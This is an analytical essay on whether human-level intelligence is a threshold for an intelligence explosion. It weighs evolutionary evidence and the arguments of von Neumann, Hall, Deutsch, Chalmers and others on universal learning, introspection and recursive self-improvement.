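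### Hard steps

The timing of human evolution may also indicate how long intelligence typically takes to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that people had appeared about halfway through the Sun's life of roughly 10 billion years. He saw no reason why the pace of evolution should be related to the lifetime of a star, and considered three possibilities. If intelligence typically evolves much faster than stars age, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth. If it typically takes about as long, the match is a strange coincidence. Carter chose the third possibility, that it typically takes far longer, so most planets never produce it and the lucky few that do tend to produce it late.

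On his account, human evolution included one or more "hard steps". *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines these as steps "against the odds within the allowed time". The chance of completing n hard steps by time t is roughly proportional to tⁿ, so on planets where all n steps occur, the last one comes on average n/(n + 1) of the way through the habitable period. That is halfway for one step and four-fifths of the way for four.

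Carter assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for as long as the Sun burned steadily, and he concluded that there were one or two steps. In newer models, the Earth stays habitable for only another one to two billion years, so people arrived about 70–80% of the way through its habitable period. That timing fits three or four steps best, but the estimate is rough. The economist Robin Hanson calculated that even with seven steps, 21% of the planets that produced intelligence would have done so as early as ours did.

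Hanson also showed why the dates can't reveal how hard each step was. If people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, those who succeed will have spent about the same time on each hard lock, whether it takes ten hours on average or a million years, because anyone who needed longer ran out of time. But the dates do limit how many hard steps there were. Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one is likely to have occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. So the change from ape to human probably didn't require a long series of very unlikely events, though it may have required one.

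Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, doubt that there were any hard steps. The most popular candidates are the origins of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. People think these events were improbable mainly because each seems to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer other explanations for this. The first lineage to succeed may have taken all the available space, or changed the environment so that no other lineage could follow. Other lineages may also have succeeded and then died out without leaving a trace.

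Biologists long thought, for instance, that complex cells had only once turned captured bacteria into the structures plants use for photosynthesis. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had died out in the distant past, scientists would almost certainly never have recognised them as a second case.

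Both explanations could apply to humans. Several related species, such as Neanderthals, may have been developing human-like intelligence. Our ancestors may have driven them to extinction, though researchers still dispute this.

Mills and colleagues also propose that low oxygen delayed our arrival. People need an atmosphere with at least 53–59% of today's oxygen, and the air reached that level reliably only about 400 million years ago, when 91% of Earth's history had passed. If conditions on Earth caused the delay, Carter had no good reason to reject his first possibility, that intelligence evolves fairly readily once the environment allows it. But oxygen can't explain why only one lineage built cities in the last 400 million years, when large animals could breathe well enough.

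They don't claim to have disproved Carter's model or think *Homo sapiens* was inevitable. We have only one inhabited planet to study, so both views remain open. Better telescopes could help, since oxygen-rich atmospheres should be rare on Earth-like planets if the early steps were hard.

### A larger primate brain

Evolution may have produced human intelligence by developing a new kind of brain or by enlarging an existing one.

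Brain size alone is a poor guide to intelligence. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain is about three times as large as a person's and has about three times as many neurons, 257 billion in total. But 97.5% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. Only 5.6 billion are in the cerebral cortex, the outer layer that carries out much of the brain's planning and reasoning, compared with about 16 billion in a person. Brain size relative to body size is no better a guide, since it gives the wrong ranking for capuchin monkeys and gorillas, as *A Comparative Perspective on the Cerebello-Cerebral System and Its Link to Cognition* points out.

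Judged by neuron counts, humans look like large primates. *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* reports that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, against an estimated 28 billion for chimpanzees and 33 billion for gorillas. In *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution*, Suzana Herculano-Houzel's group found that the human brain follows the same scaling rules as other primate brains. It is remarkable only for its total number of neurons, since its mass is what one would expect for that number and the expected share of them is in the cortex.

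The biological change behind this may have been small. In laboratory-grown brain tissue, one phase of division in the cells that produce neurons lasts 17.5 hours in humans and 12.8 hours in chimpanzees. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* suggests that slight changes in gene regulation could have contributed to the larger human brain by prolonging growth before birth.

Some evidence suggests that more than size changed. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites old measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, in which the prefrontal cortex makes up nearly 30% of the neocortex in people and 17% in chimpanzees. The neuron counts are also uncertain. *The uniqueness of the human brain* compares three studies of the human cortex, which found averages of about 10, 16.5 and 21 billion neurons. Even an exact count would not prove that having more cortical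 neurons than other primates made people more intelligent.

If the scaling account is broadly right, the human mind is a larger version of an inherited design. This fits the view that people are a product of their particular history, since nothing suggests that evolution started over with a new design for general reasoning.

### Apes and small children

A bigger brain ought to improve all kinds of thinking. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested this by giving the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but had not yet formally learned to read or count. The apes lived in sanctuaries and had grown up in close contact with people. Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests over several days.

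Ten tasks were about the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. The other six were social, such as following someone's gaze or copying a solution. The children's advantage differed between the two kinds of task, but it should have been similar if people simply have more general intelligence.

| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
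|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Using a noise to find a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Understanding hints about where a reward is | 84% | 63% | 65% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

Herrmann and colleagues concluded that people have evolved special skills for learning from and communicating with others. Tomasello and Moll (2010) report that no single underlying ability, or general intelligence factor, accounted for the scores. They consider the results incompatible with the idea that people differ from apes only in "cerebral horsepower".

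Much of the children's social advantage comes from one task, copying a solution, which makes up a third of the social score though it involved only three trials. Without it, the children would average about 68% and the chimpanzees about 48%, so the gap would shrink from 38 points to 20. The children also beat the apes on three of the four tasks about physical causes. Herrmann and colleagues therefore allow that the human speciality may be understanding hidden causes in general, including other people's intentions.

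Another limitation is that human experimenters ran the tests, although earlier studies had found no sign that apes do better with their own species. The children's age is a more serious limitation, because they were two and a half and had years of brain growth ahead, while the chimpanzees were ten on average. A tie at that age can't show that adults would tie if nobody had taught them anything. The experiment shows that a striking advantage in learning from others appears early, but extra neurons might make a general difference that appears only later, so the result does not refute the scaling account of the brain.

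### Culture and individual brainpower

This early advantage could explain much of what adults can do. A child who copies well can learn in a few years what earlier generations took centuries to work out, and may then add to it. Herrmann and colleagues expect a child who grew up outside any human culture to develop few distinctively human abilities.

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues more broadly that people dominate the planet because their groups accumulate knowledge, and that individuals are less clever on their own than they think. Some of his evidence comes from stranded explorers. Burke and Wills, who crossed Australia in 1861, ran out of supplies in a region where Aboriginal people lived well. They had normal human brains but lacked the local knowledge, so they ate a plant called nardoo without preparing it properly, and starved.

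Culture can't be the whole explanation, because apes raised by people do not develop human technical skills. The sanctuary chimpanzees had spent years around humans but copied a solution on only 10% of trials. Most plausibly, biology gave people an unusual capacity to learn from others, and culture built up knowledge over thousands of generations.

Our species is perhaps 300,000 years old, and early humans probably had brains much like ours, but for nearly all of that time nobody built anything resembling a computer. This complicates the idea that people crossed a threshold by becoming intelligent enough to design machines. An individual with human intelligence would also need the knowledge people have accumulated since then to design an intelligent machine, and so would a machine equal to that individual.

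A language model trained on human writing acquires a large part of humanity's accumulated culture without following a parent's gaze or copying demonstrations, as children do. It may still lack the practical knowledge that people pass on without writing it down. The human way of acquiring culture seems to be only one of several, so a machine could reach human-level intelligence without being human-like.

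### An accident can still lie above a threshold

None of this evidence can refute the claim that human level is a tipping point. Even if human intelligence was a pure accident, the result of a few changes in gene regulation that enlarged a primate brain, there could still be a minimum level of ability that any mind needs for runaway improvement, and the accident could have put people above it. Similarly, feathers are an accident of one lineage's history, and bats and insects fly without them, but every animal that takes off has to produce more lift than its weight.

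The opposite inference also fails, because intelligence like ours could be common in the universe without being a trigger for an intelligence explosion. Eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, according to Mills and colleagues, which makes them about as predictable as anything in evolution, but nobody thinks that eyes begin to improve themselves beyond some level of eyesight. To find out whether intelligence has such a threshold, we have to ask what new abilities a mind would gain by crossing it.

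## Whether there is a threshold of unlimited learning, and whether people have crossed it

The most ambitious argument that human-level intelligence is special is that a mind above a certain level, called the universality threshold, could keep learning, and perhaps improving itself, without limit. On this view, an animal below the threshold can master only what suits its brain. If people are just above the threshold and all other animals are below it, the human level is special in nature, and a machine that reached it would also be able to learn without limit.

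### Von Neumann's complexity threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann proposed an early threshold of this general kind in a 1948 lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He developed it in lectures a year later, published in 1966 in the book *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*. He started from two observations that seem to conflict. Living things have offspring as complex as themselves, and over long periods their descendants have become far more complex. But a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes, and a machine that builds another apparently has to contain a full description of it as well as rules for assembling it, so complexity should fall with each generation.

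By complexity, or "complication", he meant how difficult and involved an object's activities are. He admitted that the idea was vague, but he could show that complexity need not fall by designing a machine that reproduces itself. It floats among loose parts and has four components:

- A, a constructor that builds any machine from a coded description
- B, a copier that duplicates any description
- C, a controller that operates A and B
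- a coded description of A, B and C together

The controller has B copy the description. It then has A follow one copy to build a new A, B and C, and attaches the other copy to the result. The offspring is as complex as its parent and can repeat the process. The machine uses the description twice, once as instructions and once as text to copy, so it never needs a description of the description.

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a critical size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while larger ones can build machines as complex as themselves or more so, a process that can become "explosive" if properly arranged. He guessed that the critical size was in the millions of elementary parts. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* later made the idea more precise, proving that in most cases a measure of reproductive capability falls irreversibly from parent to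 offspring.

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) quotes von Neumann's "explosive" passage as an argument similar to Good's forecast of an intelligence explosion. But according to the lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, von Neumann was looking for the minimum complexity that evolution by natural selection requires, which has little to do with intelligence. Bacteria are above that minimum, and they have reproduced for billions of years without designing anything.

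Von Neumann's machine also doesn't show how a maker could deliberately design something better than itself. The constructor can build a more complex machine only if it receives a more complex description, and new designs come from random changes to that description. If the machine carries an extra device, D, a change to the description of D gives the offspring a different D, which it passes on. A change to A, B or C usually leaves the machine or its offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann considered whether such machines could evolve to become more efficient a separate question, and thought it needed a clearer definition of efficiency.

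### Hall's two questions

In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) asked whether learning has a comparable threshold. He borrowed the word "universality" from computing for a level of ability at which a program could improve itself without limit. He separated the question of whether such a level exists from the question of whether people reach it. A machine might be a universal learner even if no person is.

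Hall also tried to separate how fast a machine learns from how much it can learn. He expected hardware to become 1,000 times faster for the same price within ten years of the first human-level AI. The same software could then produce a person's lifetime of intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Such a machine would be extraordinarily useful, but it could have the same limit as a slower learner and reach it sooner.

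### The case against universality

No animal is known to be a universal learner. Crows, parrots and chimpanzees all learn, but Hall pointed out that chimpanzees will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they work on it. He suggested that people might be limited in the same way. We learn language and much else during limited phases of childhood, then settle into a fairly stable understanding of the world, without any runaway self-improvement.

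We would expect chimpanzees to fail if the threshold lay between them and us, so their failure doesn't count against universality. The lack of runaway improvement in people is more relevant, but a person might be able to learn anything and still be unable to redesign a brain, and would die after a few decades.

Hall next argued from the history of AI. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference listed self-improvement as one of seven problems to study, and fifty years of attempts followed. Some programs learned from experience, but only within an area that their programmers had defined. More general programs gained new abilities only when someone programmed them in. Even AM and Eurisko, the most promising attempts, eventually stopped making progress. Sceptics called the hope of unlimited self-improvement the "bootstrap fallacy", and Hall conceded that the experimental evidence so far supported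 them.

Some of that evidence is now out of date. Hall counted automatic programming among the least developed parts of AI, and predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers rather than programmers. Language models have since become very good at programming. But the sceptics have not yet been refuted. In July 2026, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang judged in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that no deployed system had convincingly improved its own ability to improve.

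The most theoretical objection is that any learner fast enough to be useful would be limited by its inductive bias, the assumptions it brings to the evidence. Strong assumptions make learning faster but narrow what can be learned. For example, someone who expects all the berries on an island to taste alike can judge them all after tasting one, but will miss any differences between them.

Hall replied that people can acquire new biases through experience. An individual may get stuck with a bad one, but a community can try many and eventually find one that fits. The community still needs some way to decide which ideas to try and which to keep, so some bias remains. But a learner can be biased and still extremely general, which weakens the objection.

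### The case for universality

Hall's mathematical argument uses Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, which considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. In theory, the method can detect any regularity. No computer can carry it out exactly, but Hall saw no barrier to better and better approximations. He therefore saw no fixed level at which learning must stop.

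The same mathematics also limits every learner that can actually run, for a reason Hall mentions in a footnote. For any program that predicts the next digit in a string of 0s and 1s, someone can construct a string by running the program at each step and writing down the opposite of its prediction. The string follows an exact rule, but the program gets every digit wrong. A larger program could learn this string, but the same method would produce another string that the larger program gets wrong.

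So no fixed program can be a universal learner. At most, we could hope for a program that keeps turning into a better one, which is what Hall had in mind. Solomonoff's result suggests that better learners always exist, but it doesn't show that a given learner could find them.

Two of Hall's arguments come from biology. No factory can reproduce itself, so if we had never seen a cell, we might think self-reproduction was impossible. He imagined that a mind might similarly contain a "concept constructor" that could extend its own abilities. Evolution also searches for new structures and builds on what it finds, and by analogy with the failed programs it should have stalled at single-celled life. Since it didn't, it must have some way of keeping the search manageable that engineers might be able to copy. These analogies give good reason to doubt that the failed programs prove universality impossible,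 but they are not evidence that people have it, as Hall acknowledged in the case of evolution.

Hall also appealed to experience. Many people feel that they could learn anything with enough time and attention. Nobody can picture a four-dimensional object, for example, but we can learn to predict its properties, and this gets easier with practice. But the worry about unnoticed blind spots applies here too, and plenty of people reach a point in mathematics or music where they stop making progress. Hall answered that polymaths such as Leibniz seem to have no trouble with any field, but this is evidence only about what the most exceptional people can do.

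### Human uniqueness

The gap between people and chimpanzees is more impressive evidence. There are perhaps 100,000 chimpanzees, and about that many people are born every eight hours. Neanderthals had brains about 10% larger than ours, yet their technology stayed much the same for 100,000 years, according to a 1992 book that Hall admitted was out of date on Neanderthals. He argued that such an enormous difference in results needs a qualitative explanation, and that unlimited learning ability provides one.

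A small difference in degree could also explain it. Suppose each generation of a group invents one new technique and forgets 10% of those it inherited. Its stock of techniques levels off at ten, where it forgets one for each one it invents. If it forgets only 1%, the stock levels off at 100. If it forgets nothing, the stock grows without limit. A modest improvement in memory or teaching can therefore remove the limit on what a group knows without giving any member a new kind of mind.

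This explanation also fits the human advantage in learning from others, which is already large in small children. If it is right, a threshold still exists in nature, but it depends on how well a group preserves knowledge. A machine that matched one person in isolation would not necessarily cross it.

### Hall's community of researchers

Hall found the argument from the scientific community the most compelling. An individual scientist stores memories slowly, ages and dies, while the community carries on. It has learned things that contradict our inborn intuitions, such as that the ground beneath us is moving through space. Mistaken theories can hold the community back for a time, but it has repeatedly abandoned them. Hall saw no upper bound on what the community could learn in the long run. Since it consists of human minds, he reasoned that anyone who could build a human-level machine could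 also build one that emulates the community.

The lack of a visible limit to human learning is fairly weak evidence that it is unlimited, because any learner can look unlimited until it gets close to its limit. A community can clearly learn far more than any of its members, which led Hall to the unusual conclusion that the average human mind may be just below the universality threshold, while a community of researchers is above it.

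To support this, he noted that a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140 and that roughly 1% of people become scientists or engineers. He wondered whether a sped-up AI with an IQ of 100 would "simply get a lot of work done", while one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would improve itself exponentially.

The distribution of IQ scores doesn't support a threshold at 140. On the usual scale, only about 0.4% of people score that high, and the top 1% starts at about 135. More importantly, scientists are not just the people with the highest scores, and Hall conceded that IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. Even if they were, that would show only how selective the profession is, not that learning changes in kind at the score needed to enter it.

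Hall's argument for needing a community is better. Innovation often depends on a maverick who rejects the accepted view, as Alfred Wegener did when he proposed continental drift. A single mind could get stuck in its ways even if it never aged or forgot anything. Hall concluded that unlimited improvement would require a community of AIs as able as research scientists, so he expected any takeoff to be slower than writers such as Vinge and Bostrom feared.

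How much slower depends on what forming the community requires. In 2007, Hall thought that one human-level AI would need one of the world's ten or so most powerful supercomputers, so a large group of them was a distant prospect. But software is easy to copy, and a company with one research-grade AI and enough hardware could soon run thousands.

Copies of an AI could do the work of a whole research community, but they might not have its variety of views. A thousand copies of a geologist who rejects continental drift would all reject it. Developers could train or instruct the copies differently, but this would help only if it led to real disagreement about which ideas are worth pursuing.

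### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that people can understand anything that can be explained. Readers of his work therefore call people "universal explainers." The forum post *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI* quotes the book at length.

In the podcast interview *David Deutsch*, Deutsch told Patel that the argument has a hardware half and a software half. On hardware, he, like Hassabis, regards the brain as a universal computer, limited only by speed and memory, and he thinks technology can add more of both. On software, he responds to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond us just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if no amount of extra computing could help us understand something, it would be inexplicable, and that believing in such things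 is no better than believing in the supernatural.

This reply gives too little reason to think that nobody could understand what people cannot. Rees's aliens might be able to explain their physics to each other. Deutsch could answer that a person could run the aliens' program, but running a program is different from understanding it. One reader of the forum post said that, with enough paper and time, he could probably work through an enormous calculation and still not understand the result. Another accepted that a gradually enhanced version of himself might come to understand anything, but doubted that it could explain everything to the person he is now. If universal understanding requires that much enhancement, it isn't clear that ordinary people are capable of it.

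Patel raised a more practical objection. In an American survey, 21% to 24% of adults were at the lowest level of literacy and could not do tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether such people could develop the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch replied that the obstacle is culture and motivation, except in people with brain damage. He compared them to a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but doesn't want it enough to learn it.

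Patel cited the similar IQ scores of identical twins who grew up in different families. Deutsch suggested that parents might unconsciously respond to some unidentified trait that the twins share. This is possible, but he gave no independent reason to believe it. More fundamentally, nobody has unlimited time, so we can't easily test whether slow learners would eventually understand everything that fast learners do.

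If Deutsch is right, human level is a threshold, and there is no further threshold above it. He expects AI to reach general intelligence in a "jump to universality" from something much less powerful, and doubts that better imitation of people would bring a machine closer to it. In his view, a machine that had made the jump could surpass us only in speed and memory. Hall similarly concluded that if human intelligence is universal, machines will differ from us "quantitatively and not qualitatively".

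A machine that produces a lifetime's work every two weeks would still be far ahead of us, even if we could eventually understand all of it. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), Deutsch argues that people will use the same technology to speed up their own thinking. But software can run faster as soon as its owner installs a faster computer, while speeding up a brain is a much harder engineering problem.

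The long delay between the first humans and the first computers is a difficulty for the tipping-point claim, and Deutsch offers an explanation for it in the same essay. He thinks our ancestors were already creative before modern humans evolved, since a child can't copy complex skills such as fire-making without working out what each step is for. If they had used this creativity to innovate, each innovation would have made others possible, and progress would have been exponential. Instead there were "hundreds of thousands of years of near stasis".

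Deutsch blames humanity's long stagnation on cultures that used creativity to preserve traditions faithfully and brutally suppressed anything new. His explanation is speculative, and small groups that kept forgetting what they had learned might have stagnated without any oppression. Either way, if people are universal explainers, they crossed the threshold long before anything like an explosion began.

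### The introspection threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose a threshold that depends on self-reference. Von Neumann's machine needed a description of its own structure to reproduce. They argue that a self-improving AI similarly needs a working model of itself, so it can predict the effects of changing itself. They call this ability introspection, by which they mean a kind of computation, and they make no claim about consciousness.

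Their formal condition relies on a theorem that the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. Let f be any procedure that takes a program and always returns a program. Kleene proved that for some program e,

φₑ ≃ φ_f(e)

Here φₑ is the function that program e computes, and ≃ means that the two programs give the same outputs for the same inputs. This means that running e has the same effect as applying f to e's own code and running the result. So a program can work on its own code without anyone supplying that code. The simplest case is a quine, a program that prints its own text.

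Zhang and colleagues build f from three steps:

f = M ∘ V ∘ f_T

- **f_T** simulates a program for at most T steps.
- **V** evaluates the simulated run.
- **M** modifies the program's code in response.

The limit T guarantees that the simulation ends. Kleene's theorem then provides a program that simulates, evaluates and rewrites itself, and the new version can do the same. The paper's conjecture is that a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with this structure.

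They prove a version of this for programs that can deliberately rewrite any part of themselves. Unless someone supplies its code from outside, such a program must contain a coded description of its whole body and a mechanism for reading it. They also prove that a program with the right structure can reach every possible program in a finite number of steps.

The second proof shows that this is far from intelligent improvement. The program ignores its own evaluations and tries all possible strings in order of length until it reaches the target. For a 1,000-bit target, this could take about 10³⁰¹ steps. Zhang and colleagues also prove that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary change is an improvement, and they don't claim that their structure guarantees better performance.

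The condition is also easy to get around in practice. The authors accept that a system doesn't need to contain a description of itself if its surroundings provide one, though they would then say it depends on outside help. But an AI model's parameters are stored in ordinary computer files. If a company let the model read those files and train a successor, improvement could continue without the model containing a description of itself. People have no complete description of their own brains, yet they have been improving AI for decades.

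The evidence that today's language models can introspect is mixed. Zhang and colleagues report one study in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour, which suggests that the first model had some inside knowledge of itself. Another study, of 21 models, found no such advantage when models judged grammar. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but the gains level off after a few rounds. Without outside feedback, revision can make answers worse. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have only "quasi-introspection", which is partial and unreliable.

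These results are compatible with an introspection threshold, but the authors don't present them as a test of it. A model may fail to correct itself because it cannot check its answers, and a better self-model would not solve that. Scientists with poor insight into their own thinking still make progress because experiments and colleagues expose their mistakes. A proper test would compare systems with different degrees of introspection and see whether self-improvement suddenly accelerates at some point. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the change would be sudden or gradual, which would mean no sharp threshold, and nothing in the theory connects either possibility with human-level performance.

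### Why making an equal does not imply making a superior

A machine that equals its makers could build another at the same level, but Hall pointed out that this doesn't make the machine or its makers capable of unlimited improvement. Let B(x) be the most capable mind that a mind of level x can build, and let h be the human level. Building a human-level AI would show that B(h) is at least h. An explosion requires B(x) to be greater than x at h and at every level the machines reach afterwards. If B(h) is exactly h, the thousandth machine will be no more capable than the first. Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine works this way, since without errors each generation is an exact copy of the last.

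Yampolskiy thinks the fundamental open problem of the field is whether any system can intentionally invent a more capable one. He gives the example of a program that makes other programs run faster. If it were applied to its own code, it might become 20% faster the first time and 3% faster the second, and after a few more rounds it would stop improving. It would finish its work sooner, but it would not be any better at finding ways to speed up programs.

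People may still be able to build minds better than their own. A builder who doesn't know how to design a better mind could produce many variations on an existing one, test them and keep the best. Natural selection works roughly this way. To do the same, engineers would need tests that reliably identify better minds and a method of building minds that leaves room for improvement.

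## From equalling the designer to surpassing the designer

The most careful argument for an intelligence explosion also depends on a method that leaves room for improvement. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) divided Good's reasoning into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. Good's explosion began with a machine already better than any person at everything. Chalmers added the earlier steps, including the one from a machine that equals people to one that surpasses them.

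### Three levels and three premises

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence:

- **AI** is at least as intelligent as an average person.
- **AI+** is more intelligent than the most intelligent person.
- **AI++** is at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse.

He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++. He allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the other two.

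The deadlines keep the conclusion from being trivial. Robin Hanson objected that human intelligence is growing anyway, since average IQ scores rise by about three points a decade and culture keeps developing, so something like AI++ would arrive eventually without any explosion. Chalmers answered Hanson and other critics in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012). Three points a decade adds up to 90 points in 300 years, which might take people to the level of AI+ but nowhere near AI++.

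Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a ban or simple lack of interest. A lack of ability is not a defeater, so if nobody can build a better machine, the premise is false. Chalmers thought the most likely defeaters were motivational, meaning that people or machines might choose not to build the next system.

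He also treats speed and intelligence as separate, so a machine that thinks exactly as an average person does, only a thousand times faster, is AI but not AI+.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to roughly reproduce its owner's behaviour. The other is his argument from the blind process of evolution. After Shulman and Bostrom criticised the evolutionary argument, Chalmers gave it a secondary role and relied mainly on emulation. This creates a difficulty for his second premise, because emulation leaves less room for improvement than any other method.

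### Extendible methods

Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He argues that if people create AI, they will use an extendible method, that they will soon be able to extend the method, and that extending it will produce AI+. He says the last two claims follow from the definition, so only the first needs a defence.

The definition alone does not fully justify the step from AI to AI+, because AI begins at the level of an average person and AI+ begins above the most intelligent one. The extension therefore has to cover the whole upper half of the human range. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that a small, finite amount of extendibility is enough for this step. That is true only if the first AI is already near the top of the range, or if the range is narrow compared with the improvements engineers can make.

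Some methods of creating human-level intelligence may not be extendible. The standard method is biological reproduction, and Chalmers remarks that better sex would not produce genius babies. Genetic engineering might one day make reproduction extendible, but humans have always created human-level minds by reproducing, without knowing how to create better ones.

Emulation has a similar limitation. Early emulations would contain errors, and fixing them would make the emulations more intelligent. But once an emulation behaves like the original brain, adding detail only makes it a closer copy. Chalmers concludes that emulation cannot lead to AI+ unless another method supplements it. So Chalmers, a leading defender of the intelligence explosion, describes a case in which engineers completely reproduce human cognition, both how it works and what it achieves, and this alone does not trigger runaway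 growth.

The engineers might not even understand what they had built. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that designing a mind better than our own would require complete knowledge of ourselves. Chalmers replied that brute-force emulation could produce a human-level machine with little theory, and that the theory could come later, from experiments on the emulation. This is a good answer for the first premise, but for the second it amounts to a hope that the experiments will teach people enough to design a better machine.

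Chalmers expects the other methods to be extendible. He thinks people could improve a learning algorithm or a process of artificial evolution that had produced an AI, just as programmers can improve almost any program in several ways. Walsh questioned the claim about learning algorithms. He wrote that progress on them had been neither especially fast nor easy, and that many stop improving at a task however much people tune them. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but the algorithms had not improved themselves.

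Walsh objects to the second step of Chalmers's argument on the grounds that speech recognisers can't improve deep learning. This doesn't matter at that step, because people extend the method. It is more relevant to the third step, where machines have to do the work themselves. Walsh also attributes the recent advances largely to bigger data sets and deeper neural networks. If adding data and layers makes a system better, then the method is extendible in the way Chalmers needs, at least for a while.

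Chalmers finds two other possible objections implausible: that human intelligence is at or near the maximum, and that people can create minds as intelligent as their own but no more intelligent. He argues that it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached the upper limit of what is possible. In 2012 he added that mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein could all be computers of the same theoretical class, so minds much more intelligent than Einstein's may be possible without any new kind of computation.

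For most methods, a limit exactly at human level would be a strange coincidence. Methods that copy people are an exception, because their level of ability comes from the people they copy. A program that learned only by imitating people might therefore be limited to human level.

### Copies, speed and billions of existing minds

A machine as intelligent as a person would have other advantages, several of which Yampolskiy lists. Its owner could duplicate it, run it on a faster processor, add memory and edit its code. It would also need no sleep or holidays, so it could work all 168 hours of the week, more than four times the hours of someone with a 40-hour job. On this view, a machine would surpass a person as soon as it matched human intelligence, because it would already have all these advantages.

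The forum post *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes a passage from *The Beginning of Infinity* in which Deutsch saw no reason to single out AI as a revolutionary technology, since "we already have billions of humans". This is a strong objection to the idea that human-level intelligence is enough by itself to trigger an intelligence explosion, because more than 100 million people are born every year and none of them has set one off.

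The post replies that speed, copying and the ability of copies to coordinate on a goal would be transformative even without any extra intelligence. Research is the clearest example. Very few people do AI research, and each of them took more than twenty years to raise and educate. A laboratory that wants 10,000 more people like its best researcher can't hire them at any price. If that researcher were a program, the laboratory would need only the hardware to run the copies.

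That hardware could still be expensive. In his 2019 essay, while discussing whether courts could punish a machine, Deutsch pointed out that a running copy has to share the original's possessions, including the computer it runs on, so making one is very costly. He is right, because only the file is cheap to copy, and ten copies running at full speed need ten times the computing power of one. Running a mind faster and running more copies of it are therefore partly the same advantage, since a computer that can run one mind at a thousand times human speed could instead run roughly a thousand minds at human speed. However many copies it runs, though, the laboratory has to pay for the education only once.

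Deutsch's suggestion that people could speed up their own brains to keep pace covers only hardware. As the forum post points out, engineers who discover a powerful algorithm in an AI can't install it in their own neurons.

Deutsch's objection therefore does not justify dismissing digital minds, but it does change why they would matter. They would differ from the billions of existing minds in being software. A program well below human level has the same advantage, but copies of it are of little use to a laboratory if they cannot do research.

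### The fast-thinking dog

Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would arrive at any human insight after a thousand years of dog life. He used the question to distinguish "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent machine mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", something more profound that he found hard to describe. Walsh used the same example against people who expect faster hardware to bring about a singularity, arguing that a dog is unlikely to play chess however fast it thinks.

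Yampolskiy replied that a dog with thousands of years of training might well learn to play decent chess. He pointed out that some people who are missing much of their brain think almost normally, which suggests that brains are flexible. He also argued that an old Intel 286 processor can't recognise live speech but could if someone sped it up. The processor comparison supports Walsh, though, because a faster 286 recognises speech only if someone has installed a speech recognition program, and Walsh's point is that the dog has no equivalent for chess. Yampolskiy is more convincing when he says that the question will remain speculative until someone simulates a dog.

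A better reply is that a digital equal of a person would start with abilities that a dog lacks. This is probably why Everitt and colleagues note that the possibility of brain emulation undermines Walsh's argument. His dog example shows only that speed can't supply an ability that is entirely missing, since a dog makes no progress at chess at any speed. A human AI researcher makes some progress every year, so an emulation of that researcher running a thousand times as fast could do a thousand years of thinking about AI in one year.

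Chalmers similarly argued in 2012 that speed and numbers alone could produce something close to AI++, even if people were already close to the best possible way of thinking. He imagined a being that achieves in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so the being would have to think roughly 158 million times as fast as all of them together. Chalmers thought it would be at least as far above us as we are above a dog. But the Manhattan Project also had to build factories and separate uranium, and faster thinking would not have sped up the chemistry.

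None of this makes emulation an extendible method. Yampolskiy himself had argued earlier that a system that buys more of the same kind of memory is not improving itself recursively, because it gets no better at making improvements. To improve recursively, it would have to invent a faster kind of memory. Similarly, fast copies of a person increase the amount of research done but leave the researcher's abilities unchanged.

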